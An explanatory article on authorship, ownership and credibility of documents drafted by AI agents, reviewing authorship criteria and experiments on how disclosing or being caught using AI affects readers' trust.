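# How Readers and Authors Judge Documents Written by AI Agents

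## Authorship, ownership and credibility when an AI agent drafts a document

An agent-written document is a report, letter, grant proposal or similar text that an AI agent drafts wholly or mostly by itself, whoever signs it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as gathering sources, drafting, revising and filing a document, with little direction. People have long put their names to words written by speechwriters and secretaries, and agents have made this easy. Researchers in communication, human-computer interaction and research ethics now study whether readers find such texts less personal or less believable, and whether the people who sign them feel that the texts are their own.

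*FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can draft a funding proposal for a researcher to sign. The system extracts the required sections, their lengths and the formatting rules from the funder's template, and produces a research brief and an outline from the researcher's prompt and PDFs of her earlier work. It then searches the web for at least 60 relevant papers, writes a rationale from notes on them, and drafts the tasks, the objectives and two to four scientific questions. It also writes an account of the applicant's record after checking her publication list against Google Scholar and two other databases. A reviewing agent scores the draft out of ten and requests revisions until the score reaches eight or a set number of rounds runs out. The researcher can have the system pause between stages so that she can make corrections, or let it run to the finished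 PDF.

When one person writes a document unaided, that person also answers for the words, feels that they own them, and is the one readers believe. In the example, the agent wrote most of the words, but the researcher answers for them. This doesn't determine whether she feels that the proposal is hers, or whether a reviewer believes it or believes her.

### Who wrote the words

AI's contribution to a text can range from correcting a comma to writing the whole draft. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), which academic publishers can use to set their own policies, separates spelling and grammar tools that refine a person's text from prompting a model to generate text, significantly expand or rewrite it, or summarise a source. *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, from the International Committee of Medical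 Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes a similar distinction. It calls AI spell-checking generally acceptable and says editors should consider AI-generated content in the context of the work.

An AI-assisted document is one that a person writes while using AI for part of the ideas, wording or editing. In light editing, the mildest form, the person writes every sentence and the tool tidies them. In AI-assisted drafting, the model supplies some of the sentences or ideas, but the person still composes the document and decides what goes into it. In agent-written work, the agent composes the document. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, made this contrast for grants in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026), saying that generative AI may help an applicant polish an application, whereas an agent will write and submit it.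 RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises an argument by Rees and his colleague James Wilsdon that an agent with access to a researcher's publications, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals can also generate the ideas.

A person can use an agent and still write the document themselves. In Harvard Physics' *Scaffold a grant proposal*, the agent unpacks the funding call, matches each aim to a team member and verifies the citations, and the researcher writes the proposal. A document can also come close to being agent-written without a fully independent agent. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes giving Prism, OpenAI's tool for academic writing, the criteria for an Australian medical research grant, a document on what makes a good application, a title and an aim. After two hours and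 about twenty more prompts, the application was nearly finished, with "little intellectual input" from the person who would have signed it.

Many documents combine human and AI work. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, present a checklist for reporting what AI agents did in a research project and who made each decision. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent drafted the checklist items from the two researchers' input, wrote the documentation and the website, and came up with the name. The researchers wrote the paper, then reviewed and updated the agent's draft of the statement disclosing this. No single label fits the whole project. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale could, because a passage can be AI-generated and fully reviewed, or take its central idea from a model but none of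 its sentences. He proposes recording separately, down to the paragraph, how the text came about, who evaluated it and how much control the person kept, among other things.

Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, a consultation draft for research articles, reject numerical thresholds for a related reason: nobody can objectively calculate what proportion of a piece of research AI influenced. They propose asking whether AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", even if a researcher checked the result. By that test, FundingClaw's choice of scientific questions matters more than its prose, and a person who wrote up an agent's idea without AI help would still have AI use to disclose.

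### Who answers for them, and who feels they own them

The medical editors' committee, ICMJE, also publishes the definition of authorship that many scientific journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
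2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity receive proper investigation.

An agent can do the work of contributing to research and drafting a document. FundingClaw, for example, formulates research questions and writes the text. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference whose organisers solicited papers with AI as first author and expected it to have contributed substantially to planning, execution and writing. It is less clear whether an agent can approve a document. FundingClaw's reviewing agent passes a draft once the score reaches eight, which resembles approval but commits nobody to anything.

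ICMJE holds that chatbots cannot be authors because no chatbot can answer for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, also argues that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it is not a legal entity. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, the committee warns that journals may in some circumstances treat undisclosed use as misconduct.

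The signer can fall short too. If the researcher's notes contain her own idea and her own data, she meets the criterion of contribution. To meet the criterion of drafting she must at least have reviewed the agent's text critically for its content, and fixing the language would not do, since ICMJE does not accept language editing or proofreading alone as grounds for authorship. Somebody who supplies a title and an aim and then skims the result has approved the document and accepted accountability for it, while the model did most of the contributing and drafting. Nobody in that arrangement meets all four criteria. ICMJE still makes humans responsible for any submission that involved AI, so the responsibility has a holder even where authorship in the full sense does not. (The committee wrote its criteria for journal articles, and Weaver and colleagues leave grant proposals out of their draft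 standard for now. For a proposal the criteria are a yardstick, and funders set their own rules.)

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that the signer's responsibility is merely nominal unless she has what he calls authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in her contribution. She need not be able to produce the agent's result from scratch, but she must be able to reconstruct the reasoning without treating the output as sufficient justification. How demanding this is depends on what she delegated. Formatting, language editing and a mechanical search for references are routine delegation. Delegation becomes cognitive when she uses the output as a basis for deciding which claims, sources or methods should count. Using FundingClaw's list of 60 papers could still be routine delegation if she assesses each paper herself and does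 not assume that the list is complete. If she accepts the gaps in the field that the system identified from those papers, she has delegated a judgement, and on Mirończuk's account she has to evaluate it before she can take responsibility for it.

The strongest challenge to this comes from very large scientific collaborations. Levy, whose 2025 argument Mirończuk takes up, observes that often nobody in them can answer for the whole paper, so the inability to do so cannot by itself disqualify an AI system from authorship. Mirończuk responds that each contributor need only be able to answer for the claims in their own part. That seems a fair reply for a paper with two hundred authors, but it does not help someone who signs a proposal alone, because every claim the agent shaped falls within her part. Her signature makes her liable, so a funder could hold her to the proposal whether or not she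 understands it. But signing does not make her able to answer a question about the third work package, and that matters to anyone who takes a signed text as testimony, a statement the speaker vouches for.

Psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, is separate from both legal ownership and accountability. A junior colleague may feel that a chapter is his although only the professor's name is on it. The researcher in the example could answer competently for every line of her proposal and still feel that she is presenting somebody else's work. This feeling probably depends as much on how AI took part as on how many words it supplied. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, describe AI's part by how replaceable its contribution was, how much effort the writer made, how deliberately the writer steered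 it, and how directly its output went into the text.

### Whom readers believe

Credibility is how far readers believe a text and its author. Communication researchers divide it, much as Aristotle did in the *Rhetoric*, into competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. McCroskey and Teven's *Source Credibility Measures* (1999) measures each component with six pairs of opposites on a seven-point scale. The competence pairs include expert/inexpert and informed/uninformed, and the trustworthiness pairs include honest/dishonest and ethical/unethical. For goodwill, people rate whether the source "cares about me" and has their interests at heart. The three scores tend to rise and fall together, but users are instructed not to add them up because they measure different things. For example, a reviewer might find an applicant highly expert without being able to judge her goodwill.

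Personal quality is how far a text seems to carry a particular person's voice, effort and sincerity. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as a social act that conveys an author's intention, effort and emotion. A text can be credible without personal quality. For example, a proposal in smooth, generic prose may persuade a reviewer that the applicant is expert and honest without sounding like her. A rambling application with a budget that does not add up may also be unmistakably its author's own and convince nobody of her competence. The researcher in Future Campus, who had reused the title and aim of a failed application, found that the human version got bogged down in "what ifs" while the model's was clear and confident. The doubts may well have been the more personal part, but the comparison is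 one writer's impression of one pair of drafts.

The trustworthiness measure partly overlaps with personal quality. One of its six word pairs is phony/genuine, so a reader who finds the prose insincere rates the author as less trustworthy, and some of the lost trust a study reports may be lost personal quality. The original instructions also asked people to rate their manager, whom they knew. Readers of an agent-written proposal could be rating the researcher, the agent or the prose, depending on how the experimenters word the question.

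### Separating the words from their stated origin

A reader may think less of an agent-written proposal because of how it reads, or because someone told them an AI wrote it. The text effect is the difference in readers' ratings caused by the wording when nobody says who or what wrote it. The label effect is the difference caused by telling readers that AI wrote the same text.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, explain why an experiment on pictures of faces cannot separate the effects of actual and stated origin if it varies only one of them. If researchers change only the item, viewers still form beliefs about its origin, which the experiment doesn't control. If researchers change only the label on items that all have the same origin, they can estimate the label's effect, but not whether human-made and AI-made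 items would be judged differently, or what happens when a label is false. Researchers can avoid both problems by pairing each actual origin with each stated origin.

Suppose reviewers rate how trustworthy applicants are on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers wrote half of the proposals unaided, and AI agents wrote the other half. The ratings below are invented.

| Who actually wrote it | Readers told that a human wrote it | Readers told that AI wrote it | Readers told nothing |
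|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Agent | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The "human" and "AI" columns make up the two-by-two design. The added column, for readers told nothing, gives the text effect directly, with the agent's text rated 5.4 and the researcher's 5.0, a difference of 0.4 points in the agent's favour. The label effect is the difference along a row. Labelling the agent's text AI-written instead of human-written lowers its rating from 5.6 to 4.8, and the researcher's text loses the same 0.8 points, from 5.2 to 4.4. A simpler study that used only truthful labels would compare the researcher's text under a human label (5.2) with the agent's text under an AI label (4.8). The 0.4-point gap would suggest that readers mildly dislike how agents write, but these invented readers prefer the agent's text and rate either text lower when it is labelled AI-written.

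The size of the label effect also depends on the baseline. Compared with the score from readers told nothing, the AI label lowers the score of the agent's text by 0.6 points instead of 0.8, so label effects from studies with different comparison groups are not exactly comparable. The two effects also need not simply add. If the agent's text had scored 4.1 under the AI label, the label would have lowered its score by 1.5 points but lowered the score of the researcher's text by only 0.8. Statisticians call this difference of 0.7 an interaction, and here it would mean that the label lowers scores more when it is true.

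Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used both layouts to study relationship advice. Their first experiment had all three columns, and their second dropped the unlabelled group to give a two-by-two. The first used 100 texts, half by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five random texts under a single label, regardless of who wrote them. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had been told and sensibly excluded those who remembered wrongly, since a label has little effect if nobody notices it. The texts were the ones earlier judges had rated most human-sounding in a larger collection, and both the people and the model had written them under instructions to convey humanness. Any text effect should therefore be read with caution, because it applies to AI writing that already passes for a person's, and an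 agent's ordinary output might do better or worse.

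## Readers told how much of a text AI wrote

People who admit that AI helped with a document may also have to say how much of it AI wrote, and readers might accept a text that is a tenth AI-written but object to one that is entirely AI-written. Nakano and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo, varied that share. They had GPT-4o write 18 texts in English, translated them into Japanese and corrected the translations by hand. There were three texts for each of six purposes: persuading, interacting with others, reflecting, describing, exploring a question and imagining. The texts ranged from a letter to a friend in hospital to an encyclopedia entry about an animal, and averaged about 20 sentences.

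The researchers recruited 261 participants on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant read four texts and rated the supposed author of each on 27 statements, from −3 to +3. The statements about trustworthiness, caring and competence came from McCroskey and Teven's credibility scales, and the rest covered likability and whether participants wanted more to do with the author. Participants then saw a notice that some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, "was generated or edited by AI", with the sentences concerned highlighted, and answered the same questions again. AI had actually written every sentence, and the highlighted ones were a random selection.

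Each reader rated the same text before and after the notice, so the difference between the two ratings is the effect of the label. The researchers kept 990 evaluations, five for each combination of text and percentage.

### From coefficients to points

The researchers subtracted each reader's first score from the second and fitted a linear mixed-effects model to the difference. In words:

change in score = intercept + slope × stated AI share + purpose + reader's AI literacy + interactions + reader's own offset + error

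The offset makes the model "mixed". Each person gave up to four evaluations, and someone who rates authors harshly will probably do so every time, so four ratings from one reader carry less information than four from different people. The model estimates how much readers differ in harshness and separates this from the effects of share and purpose. The interactions allow the slope to differ between kinds of text and kinds of reader. Descriptive writing is the reference category, so the coefficient for any other purpose is a difference from descriptive writing.

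For trustworthiness the slope is −3.236, and the paper's other figures fit a stated share measured in standard deviations from its average. The eleven percentages average 50, with a standard deviation of 31.6 points. The intercept of −4.676 is therefore the change in score for a descriptive text that readers believe is half AI-made, and the slope is the further change for each additional 32 points. If the share ran from 0 to 1 instead, it would account for only about 2% of the variation in how far scores changed. Share, purpose and literacy together account for 22%, and the coefficients for purpose and literacy are far too small to make up the difference. The standard errors would also have to be about three times as large as those in the paper.

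These scores are totals over six statements, or seven for likability. Dividing by the number of statements gives the change on the seven-point scale:

| Impression of the author | Descriptive text, 50% AI | Interpersonal text, 50% AI | Each further 10 points of AI, descriptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.78 | −1.11 | −0.17 |
| Caring | −0.41 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Competence | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
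| Likability | −0.57 | −1.12 | −0.17 |

For an encyclopedia entry with a stated AI share of 80%, which is 0.95 standard deviations above the average, the expected change in the trustworthiness total is −4.676 − 0.95 × 3.236, or about −7.75. That is −1.3 points per statement. The expected change per statement is +0.07 at 0%, which is practically no change, and −1.63 at 100%. Competence falls about half as fast as trustworthiness as the stated share rises.

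Readers varied a good deal around these averages. The offsets for trustworthiness have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points per statement, so some readers barely changed their rating of the author while others lowered it by well over a point. The model also fits a straight line, so it cannot show a threshold, even if most of the drop came from the first tenth of AI text.

An agent-written report belongs at the 100% end of the scale. The closest match among the 18 texts is a report analysing the impact of a new policy, which the researchers classed as exploratory. For exploratory texts at 100%, the model's estimated loss is about 1.5 points on trustworthiness and 1.1 on competence. But "generated or edited" covers both a document that an agent composed and one that a person wrote and AI then polished throughout, so readers could have imagined either. The researchers also acknowledge that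 the percentage counts all sentences equally, so a highlighted thesis statement contributed as much as a highlighted aside.

### Doubts about sincerity and doubts about expertise

The interpersonal texts were an email to a friend after a long silence, a letter of thanks and the letter to the friend in hospital. When readers were told that AI wrote half the text, writers' ratings for likability and caring fell about half a point more for interpersonal texts than for descriptive ones, and their ratings for trustworthiness fell a third of a point more.

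Readers' explanations also differed by purpose. GPT-5 sorted the 929 explanations into nine themes, and two of the researchers checked the sorting. Each purpose had 165 evaluations, so the counts are roughly comparable. For the letters, 22 comments were about a missing human touch, 29 were about AI having no place in such a message, and only seven were about the author's credibility or expertise. For descriptive texts, 39 comments were about credibility or expertise and 11 were about either of the other two complaints. For exploratory texts, the counts were 37 and 14.

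The label raised a different concern for each kind of text. A reader of the hospital letter wanted encouragement from the friend "in their own voice", a complaint that the letter wasn't personal enough. A reader of a descriptive text marked 80% AI objected that it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". This is closer to doubting the author's testimony, since the author might be vouching for facts nobody had checked. Trustworthiness ratings fell for both kinds of writing, probably because the scale covers honesty and genuineness together.

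The six categories are coarse, though. Persuasive writing included an apology letter as well as a political speech and a comment on a news article. It drew 25 remarks that AI was out of place, nearly as many as the letters did. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology described as only 10% AI-written.

Studies in other countries also found that judgements depended on what the AI was used for. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six preregistered studies from 2025, in which Scott Claessens and colleagues asked 3,935 British participants about people who hand tasks to AI. Participants were harshest about love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw people who used AI for these as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when those people finished the task themselves and were open about using AI.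 They were far less critical of using AI for computer code and daily schedules.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 US professionals about supervisors' messages. According to HR Dive, more than eight in ten considered the supervisor sincere when AI had given little help, compared with 40% to 52% when it had given a lot. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, the emails looked professional, but medium or heavy AI help put the manager's trustworthiness at risk even in routine communication. Readers of an agent-written document could likewise admire the prose but trust the signer less.

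### Did AI make the letter writers look competent?

Nakano and colleagues' coefficients do not support their claim that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in persuasive and interpersonal writing. For interpersonal writing, the summary table gives the coefficient as -1.853, but the appendix gives its confidence interval as 0.861 to 2.845. A negative coefficient cannot have that interval, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

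Even if the coefficient is positive, it only compares letters with descriptive texts, whose authors lost 3.866 points on the competence total at a 50% AI share. Adding the two gives −2.013, a loss of about a third of a point per statement. If the minus sign is right after all, the loss is nearly a full point per statement. The sum is above zero only when the stated share is below about 14%, and it peaks at +0.13 per statement at a share of zero, when readers believed the author had used no AI. Persuasive and imaginative texts also have positive coefficients, but their authors still lost about 0.4 points per statement at 50%.

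AI use therefore hurt the apparent competence of letter writers less than that of people who wrote manuals or encyclopedia entries. The comments fit the explanation that few people read a get-well letter for signs of expertise, so they had little opinion of the writer's competence to revise when they learned about the AI.

### Readers who know AI well

Participants finished by rating their own AI literacy on three scales: using AI tools to solve problems, recognising when AI is present, and resisting its influence on their decisions. Ratings fell less steeply among more literate readers as the AI-written share rose. For a reader one standard deviation above average in literacy, the slope for trustworthiness is −2.606 instead of −3.236, about a fifth shallower. The slope is also about a fifth shallower for likability, a quarter for competence and 15% for caring, with a different literacy scale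 involved in each case. The paper is inconsistent about which scale matters for trustworthiness, listing recognition of AI in the summary table but skill in using it in the appendix.

The researchers conclude that AI-literate readers were more tolerant and sometimes even appreciative. When AI was said to have written all of a descriptive text, its author lost about 1.4 points of likability with an average reader and 1.1 with one who was a standard deviation more confident of recognising AI. The smaller loss is still large. The evidence of appreciation is mostly 69 comments expressing surprise or admiration, whose writers tended to rate their own literacy higher. These literacy ratings measure confidence. All the participants had just read four texts by GPT-4o, but the study did not test whether those who felt able to recognise AI had noticed.

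Reviewers of grant proposals and readers of technical reports probably know more about AI than the average member of the public, so they may react somewhat less. Given these figures, though, a person signing a document would be unwise to assume that readers who know more about AI will be indifferent.

### Rating the same text twice

A weakness of the Tokyo design is that it suggests to people that they ought to change their minds. Participants rated an author, learned something about the author, and then rated the same author again on the same statements, with a box for explaining any change. The researchers first presented the task as a survey about the quality of written messages and revealed its real purpose after the initial rating. By the second text, most people would have been expecting a notice about AI and would have given even their "before" ratings with that in mind.

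The comments also show how readily readers found reasons in the text once they had the notice. AI had written the whole text and the highlighting was random, but some readers described separate AI and human contributions. One thought that AI had handled the technical side and the person the emotional side, and another liked how much shorter the sentences had become after AI's editing. A further 132 comments complained of mechanical or unnatural style. Some of these readers may have noticed real awkwardness in GPT-4o's prose, but they had already rated the same sentences once, and they made the complaint while explaining why their view had changed.

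The 0% condition partly guards against the possibility that answering the questions twice lowers scores by itself. Its 90 evaluations went through the same two rounds, and the model's estimate of the change in trustworthiness was close to zero. The condition cannot rule out that people told AI wrote 70% of a text responded the way they thought a reader should. The 0% notice also gave readers new information, and several participants praised the author's skill or sincerity on learning that a person had written everything.

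The timing of the disclosure also matters. The procedure resembles a reader finding out after forming an impression of the text, whereas a reviewer who reads a disclosure statement on the first page of a proposal has no earlier impression to defend or abandon.

### One label per reader

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) collected ratings only once, after disclosure. Their preregistered experiment at Macquarie University gave each participant a short work email or social media post in favour of remote work from someone called JT. Participants then read that JT had written it without AI, that JT had written part of it and used an AI tool to refine and present the thoughts, or that an AI tool had written it without any assistance or oversight from JT. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how trustworthy JT seemed, whether the message seemed to reflect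 what JT really believed (the researchers' main measure of authenticity), and how likely they were to use the information in forming their own opinion.

| What readers learned | Trustworthiness, post / email | Authenticity, post / email | Would use the information, post / email |
|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 / 5.53 | 5.75 / 5.59 | 5.20 / 5.55 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 / 5.38 | 5.20 / 5.39 | 4.74 / 5.46 |
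| AI alone | 4.15 / 4.11 | 4.36 / 4.12 | 4.30 / 4.23 |

When AI was the sole writer, JT lost about 1.4 points of trustworthiness in both media. In Nakano and colleagues' model, the drop is 1.7 points between a stated AI share of 0% and one of 100%. The scales, texts and countries differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the penalty evidently doesn't depend on having people rate the same author twice. Schilke and Reimann also found, in thirteen experiments across other kinds of work, that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. Neither the Tokyo nor the Macquarie experiment compared human with AI wording, so neither shows which text readers would prefer in blind review.

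AI help lowered JT's trustworthiness by 0.79 points in a social media post but by only 0.15 in a work email, a drop well within chance. The researchers suggest that people expect personal expression on social media, while at work they accept AI as a tool so long as a person stays in control. These findings fit the Tokyo results by purpose, and they favour the signer of an AI-assisted report over the signer of an agent-written one. However, the "AI alone" wording rules out any oversight by JT, whereas someone who commissions a report from an agent may well brief the agent, then check and correct the report. Such a person falls somewhere between the second and third rows, but the experiment doesn't show where.

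The researchers analysed only the 547 of 642 participants who correctly recalled who had written the message. Those who misremembered made up 4% of the human condition, 18% of the condition where AI had helped and 22% of the condition where it had written everything. Most of those who got it wrong in the two AI conditions answered that a human was the author. Excluding the participants who misremembered could have left an unusually attentive or suspicious group, so the researchers repeated the analysis with all 642 and found the same pattern. Adjusting for experience with AI did not change the main effects. This is compatible with the Tokyo finding on literacy, because the adjustment tests whether experience explains the penalty, not whether experienced readers impose a smaller one.

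### Wanting disclosure and marking it down

At the end of Sahebi and colleagues' survey, participants rated it important to disclose the use of AI to help write a text, with a mean of 5.40 out of 7. They did not expect disclosure to make people judge the text more negatively, with a mean of 4.17 on a scale where 4 was neutral and higher scores were more positive. Yet participants who learned that AI had been involved gave lower ratings. The researchers call this the disclosure paradox and warn that it rewards people who don't disclose their use of AI.

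They acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general attitudes with the ratings of JT. No participant read a message in which JT had used AI without disclosing it, so the experiment compares "AI wrote this" with "a person wrote this", not disclosure with silence. The question about expected bias also concerned only someone who used AI *to help* write a text. Participants predicted that they would not mind such help, which was nearly right for a work email but wrong for a social media post. The largest penalties fell on text that AI wrote alone. There is therefore good evidence that readers penalize text written by an agent, but no direct evidence that they failed to foresee this.

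The amount of detail in the notice may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, although readers checked sources more often after either kind. With only 40 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop after the one-line disclosure, and JT lost a lot of trust after a single sentence. Still, the Tokyo notice was detailed, giving a percentage and highlighting every supposed AI sentence, and a plain acknowledgement might do less harm.

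Writers are less inclined than readers to want AI use disclosed. Fang and colleagues gave each of 727 US adults a short description of a piece of AI-assisted writing, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Readers were more likely to say yes when the writer could not have produced the text without AI, when AI had taken the lead, and when its words went into the final text nearly unchanged. How much effort the writer had put in made no detectable difference. That is surprising given the 103 comments in Tokyo about laziness and lost agency, and it suggests that people may resent low effort without thinking writers must disclose it.

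The kind of text made no clear difference either, which seems to conflict with Nakano and colleagues' results. But the texts in this study were for evaluating the writer, learning or entertainment, and none was a letter to a friend, which drew the heaviest penalties in Nakano's study. Participants were also asked whether AI use should be disclosed, not what they thought of a writer who disclosed it. Those with higher AI literacy were less likely to consider disclosure necessary, a finding the researchers treat as exploratory.

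Readers and writers disagreed most about disclosure when the AI took the lead. In that case, with the other three features at their low setting, the odds that a writer would call disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than a reader's (a coefficient of −1.593 on the log-odds scale). Close steering by the writer adds 1.547, which nearly closes the gap, because readers then cared less about disclosure and writers cared slightly more. An agent that gathers the sources and drafts the document with little direction has taken the lead, which is also when readers most want to be told.

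## Trust in people who disclose, hide or are caught using AI

People who sign an agent's work can disclose that they used AI and face a disclosure penalty, meaning a loss of trust. They can also keep quiet and risk exposure, meaning that somebody else reveals it. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study called disclosure important but judged JT less favorably for disclosing, though none of them judged a JT who had kept quiet.

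Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, have compared disclosing AI use with staying silent about it and with being exposed. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and organisations such as investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not disclose it.

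### Who lost trust, and what failed to help

The university's press release, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), describes research with over 5,000 participants in total. It reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after they disclosed it. Job applicants who admitted that AI had written their cover letters also lost trust, and theirs is the case in the release closest to an agent-written document.

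These percentages are hard to compare with differences in points because they depend on where the rating scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4.2 is a 16% drop in the score, but on a scale that starts at 1 it is 20% of the distance to the bottom. Still, the penalty seems to have been roughly similar in quite different jobs.

Trust still fell with every softer wording the researchers tried, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. This is discouraging for someone who commissions a report from an agent and checks it carefully, since they would naturally add a line saying so. But in the Macquarie experiment, admitting that AI had refined a work email did JT almost no harm.

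The penalty also appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though a mandatory statement gives no evidence of the person's motives. But a short experiment cannot show how reviewers would react after years of reading the same statement in nearly every application, when it would no longer single anyone out.

When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Reimann says in the release that it persisted even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Similarly, in the Tokyo experiment, ratings fell less among AI-literate readers but still fell substantially.

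### Why admitting AI use looks improper

The researchers attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that the person's conduct seems less proper for the setting. People take it for granted that a human does the work, so they see someone who discloses using AI as departing from the norm. That makes the person seem less predictable and therefore riskier to rely on. Three of the thirteen experiments tested this explanation with different designs, and in each, lower perceived legitimacy helped explain the lost trust.

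Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three perceptions. Typicality is whether the work was done in the normal way, commitment is whether the person is dedicated to the job, and authenticity is whether the person is sincere and the result reflects their own judgement.

They first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she was using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Fifty-four saw nothing inappropriate. The other 76 answered three prompts about their objections, and ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it raised each concern. Typicality scored highest under the first prompt, commitment under the second and authenticity under the third.

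The prompts almost guaranteed this pattern. The first defined legitimacy as acting in line with "common practice", the second as "doing their job properly", and the third as doing the right thing and being "sincere". When prompted, people readily voiced these objections, for example that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". As the researchers acknowledge, the answers do not show whether people would raise the same concerns unprompted.

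The second study was an experiment in which 94 people pictured themselves working in a warehouse and read the managing director's notice dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and half saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. Most people would expect some personal care in a dismissal notice, so the gap might be smaller for a quarterly report.

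The researchers then estimated how much of this 0.43-point gap each perception explained. Taken one at a time, typicality accounted for 0.37 points, authenticity for 0.52 and commitment for 0.63. The last two exceed the whole gap, so some other effect of disclosure must have raised trust. With commitment held equal, disclosing would have raised trust by about 0.2 points. This might be a small reward for candour, outweighed by the loss of perceived commitment, but 94 people are too few to distinguish it from chance.

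Schilke and Reimann argue that AI use first strikes people as abnormal, which then makes them doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. The experiment supports these links better than their order. The researchers randomly assigned the disclosure but only measured the three perceptions, and they caution that the order remains untested. When they analyzed all three perceptions together, how normal the AI use seemed had almost no separate effect on trust. The simplest reading is that people trusted the director less because he seemed not to have made an effort or meant what he wrote.

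### The cost of being found out

Participants in the Arizona experiments trusted someone less when that person's AI use was exposed than when the person disclosed it. The exposure might come from an AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote, or from another source. Schilke calls exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, a University of South Carolina experiment by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested how disclosing AI use and being caught hiding it affect an agency's credibility. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw no mention of AI. A final group saw unlabelled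 posts, then read that news reports had found the agency was using AI for posts like these and had chosen not to say so. All participants then rated the agency on items from McCroskey and Teven's credibility scales. The posts were genuine CDC material that, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI.

On a seven-point scale, the group that learned about the AI from news reports rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than the groups that saw a label from the start. The researchers report a loss of 0.18 points for disclosure, yet they also conclude that early disclosure did not harm the agency's credibility. These results are consistent if the 0.18 is an average over everyone who heard about AI at any stage, two groups early and one late. With groups of equal size, an early loss of about 0.01 points and a late loss of about 0.51 would produce that average.

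Readers who saw the label rated the posts 0.18 points less credible. The researchers also state that these readers knew 17% less of the content, but that figure comes from a logistic regression coefficient of −0.19, which means their odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower. Since participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly, this is a difference of roughly three percentage points.

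The label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", which fits the Arizona result on softer wordings. Long and colleagues contrast this with Altay and Gilardi's finding that the penalty disappeared when readers were given a definition explaining AI's limited part. More detail does not reliably help, since in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* the detailed notices were the ones that lowered trust. Telling readers how little AI did may reassure them, while listing everything it did may have the opposite effect, but no experiment here has compared the two directly.

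In the South Carolina case, people learned that AI had made the posts, that the agency had concealed this, and that journalists had caught it. The agency was also a well-known institution. The half-point gap is therefore only a rough guide to what would happen to an individual whose colleague noticed a suspicious paragraph.

### When hiding costs less

Let *d* be the trust that a writer loses by disclosing, *e* the trust lost through exposure, and *p* the chance of exposure for a writer who hides. Disclosing costs *d* for certain. Hiding costs *e* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *p* × *e*. Hiding therefore costs less on average when

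*p* × *e* < *d*, or equivalently *p* < *d*/*e*.

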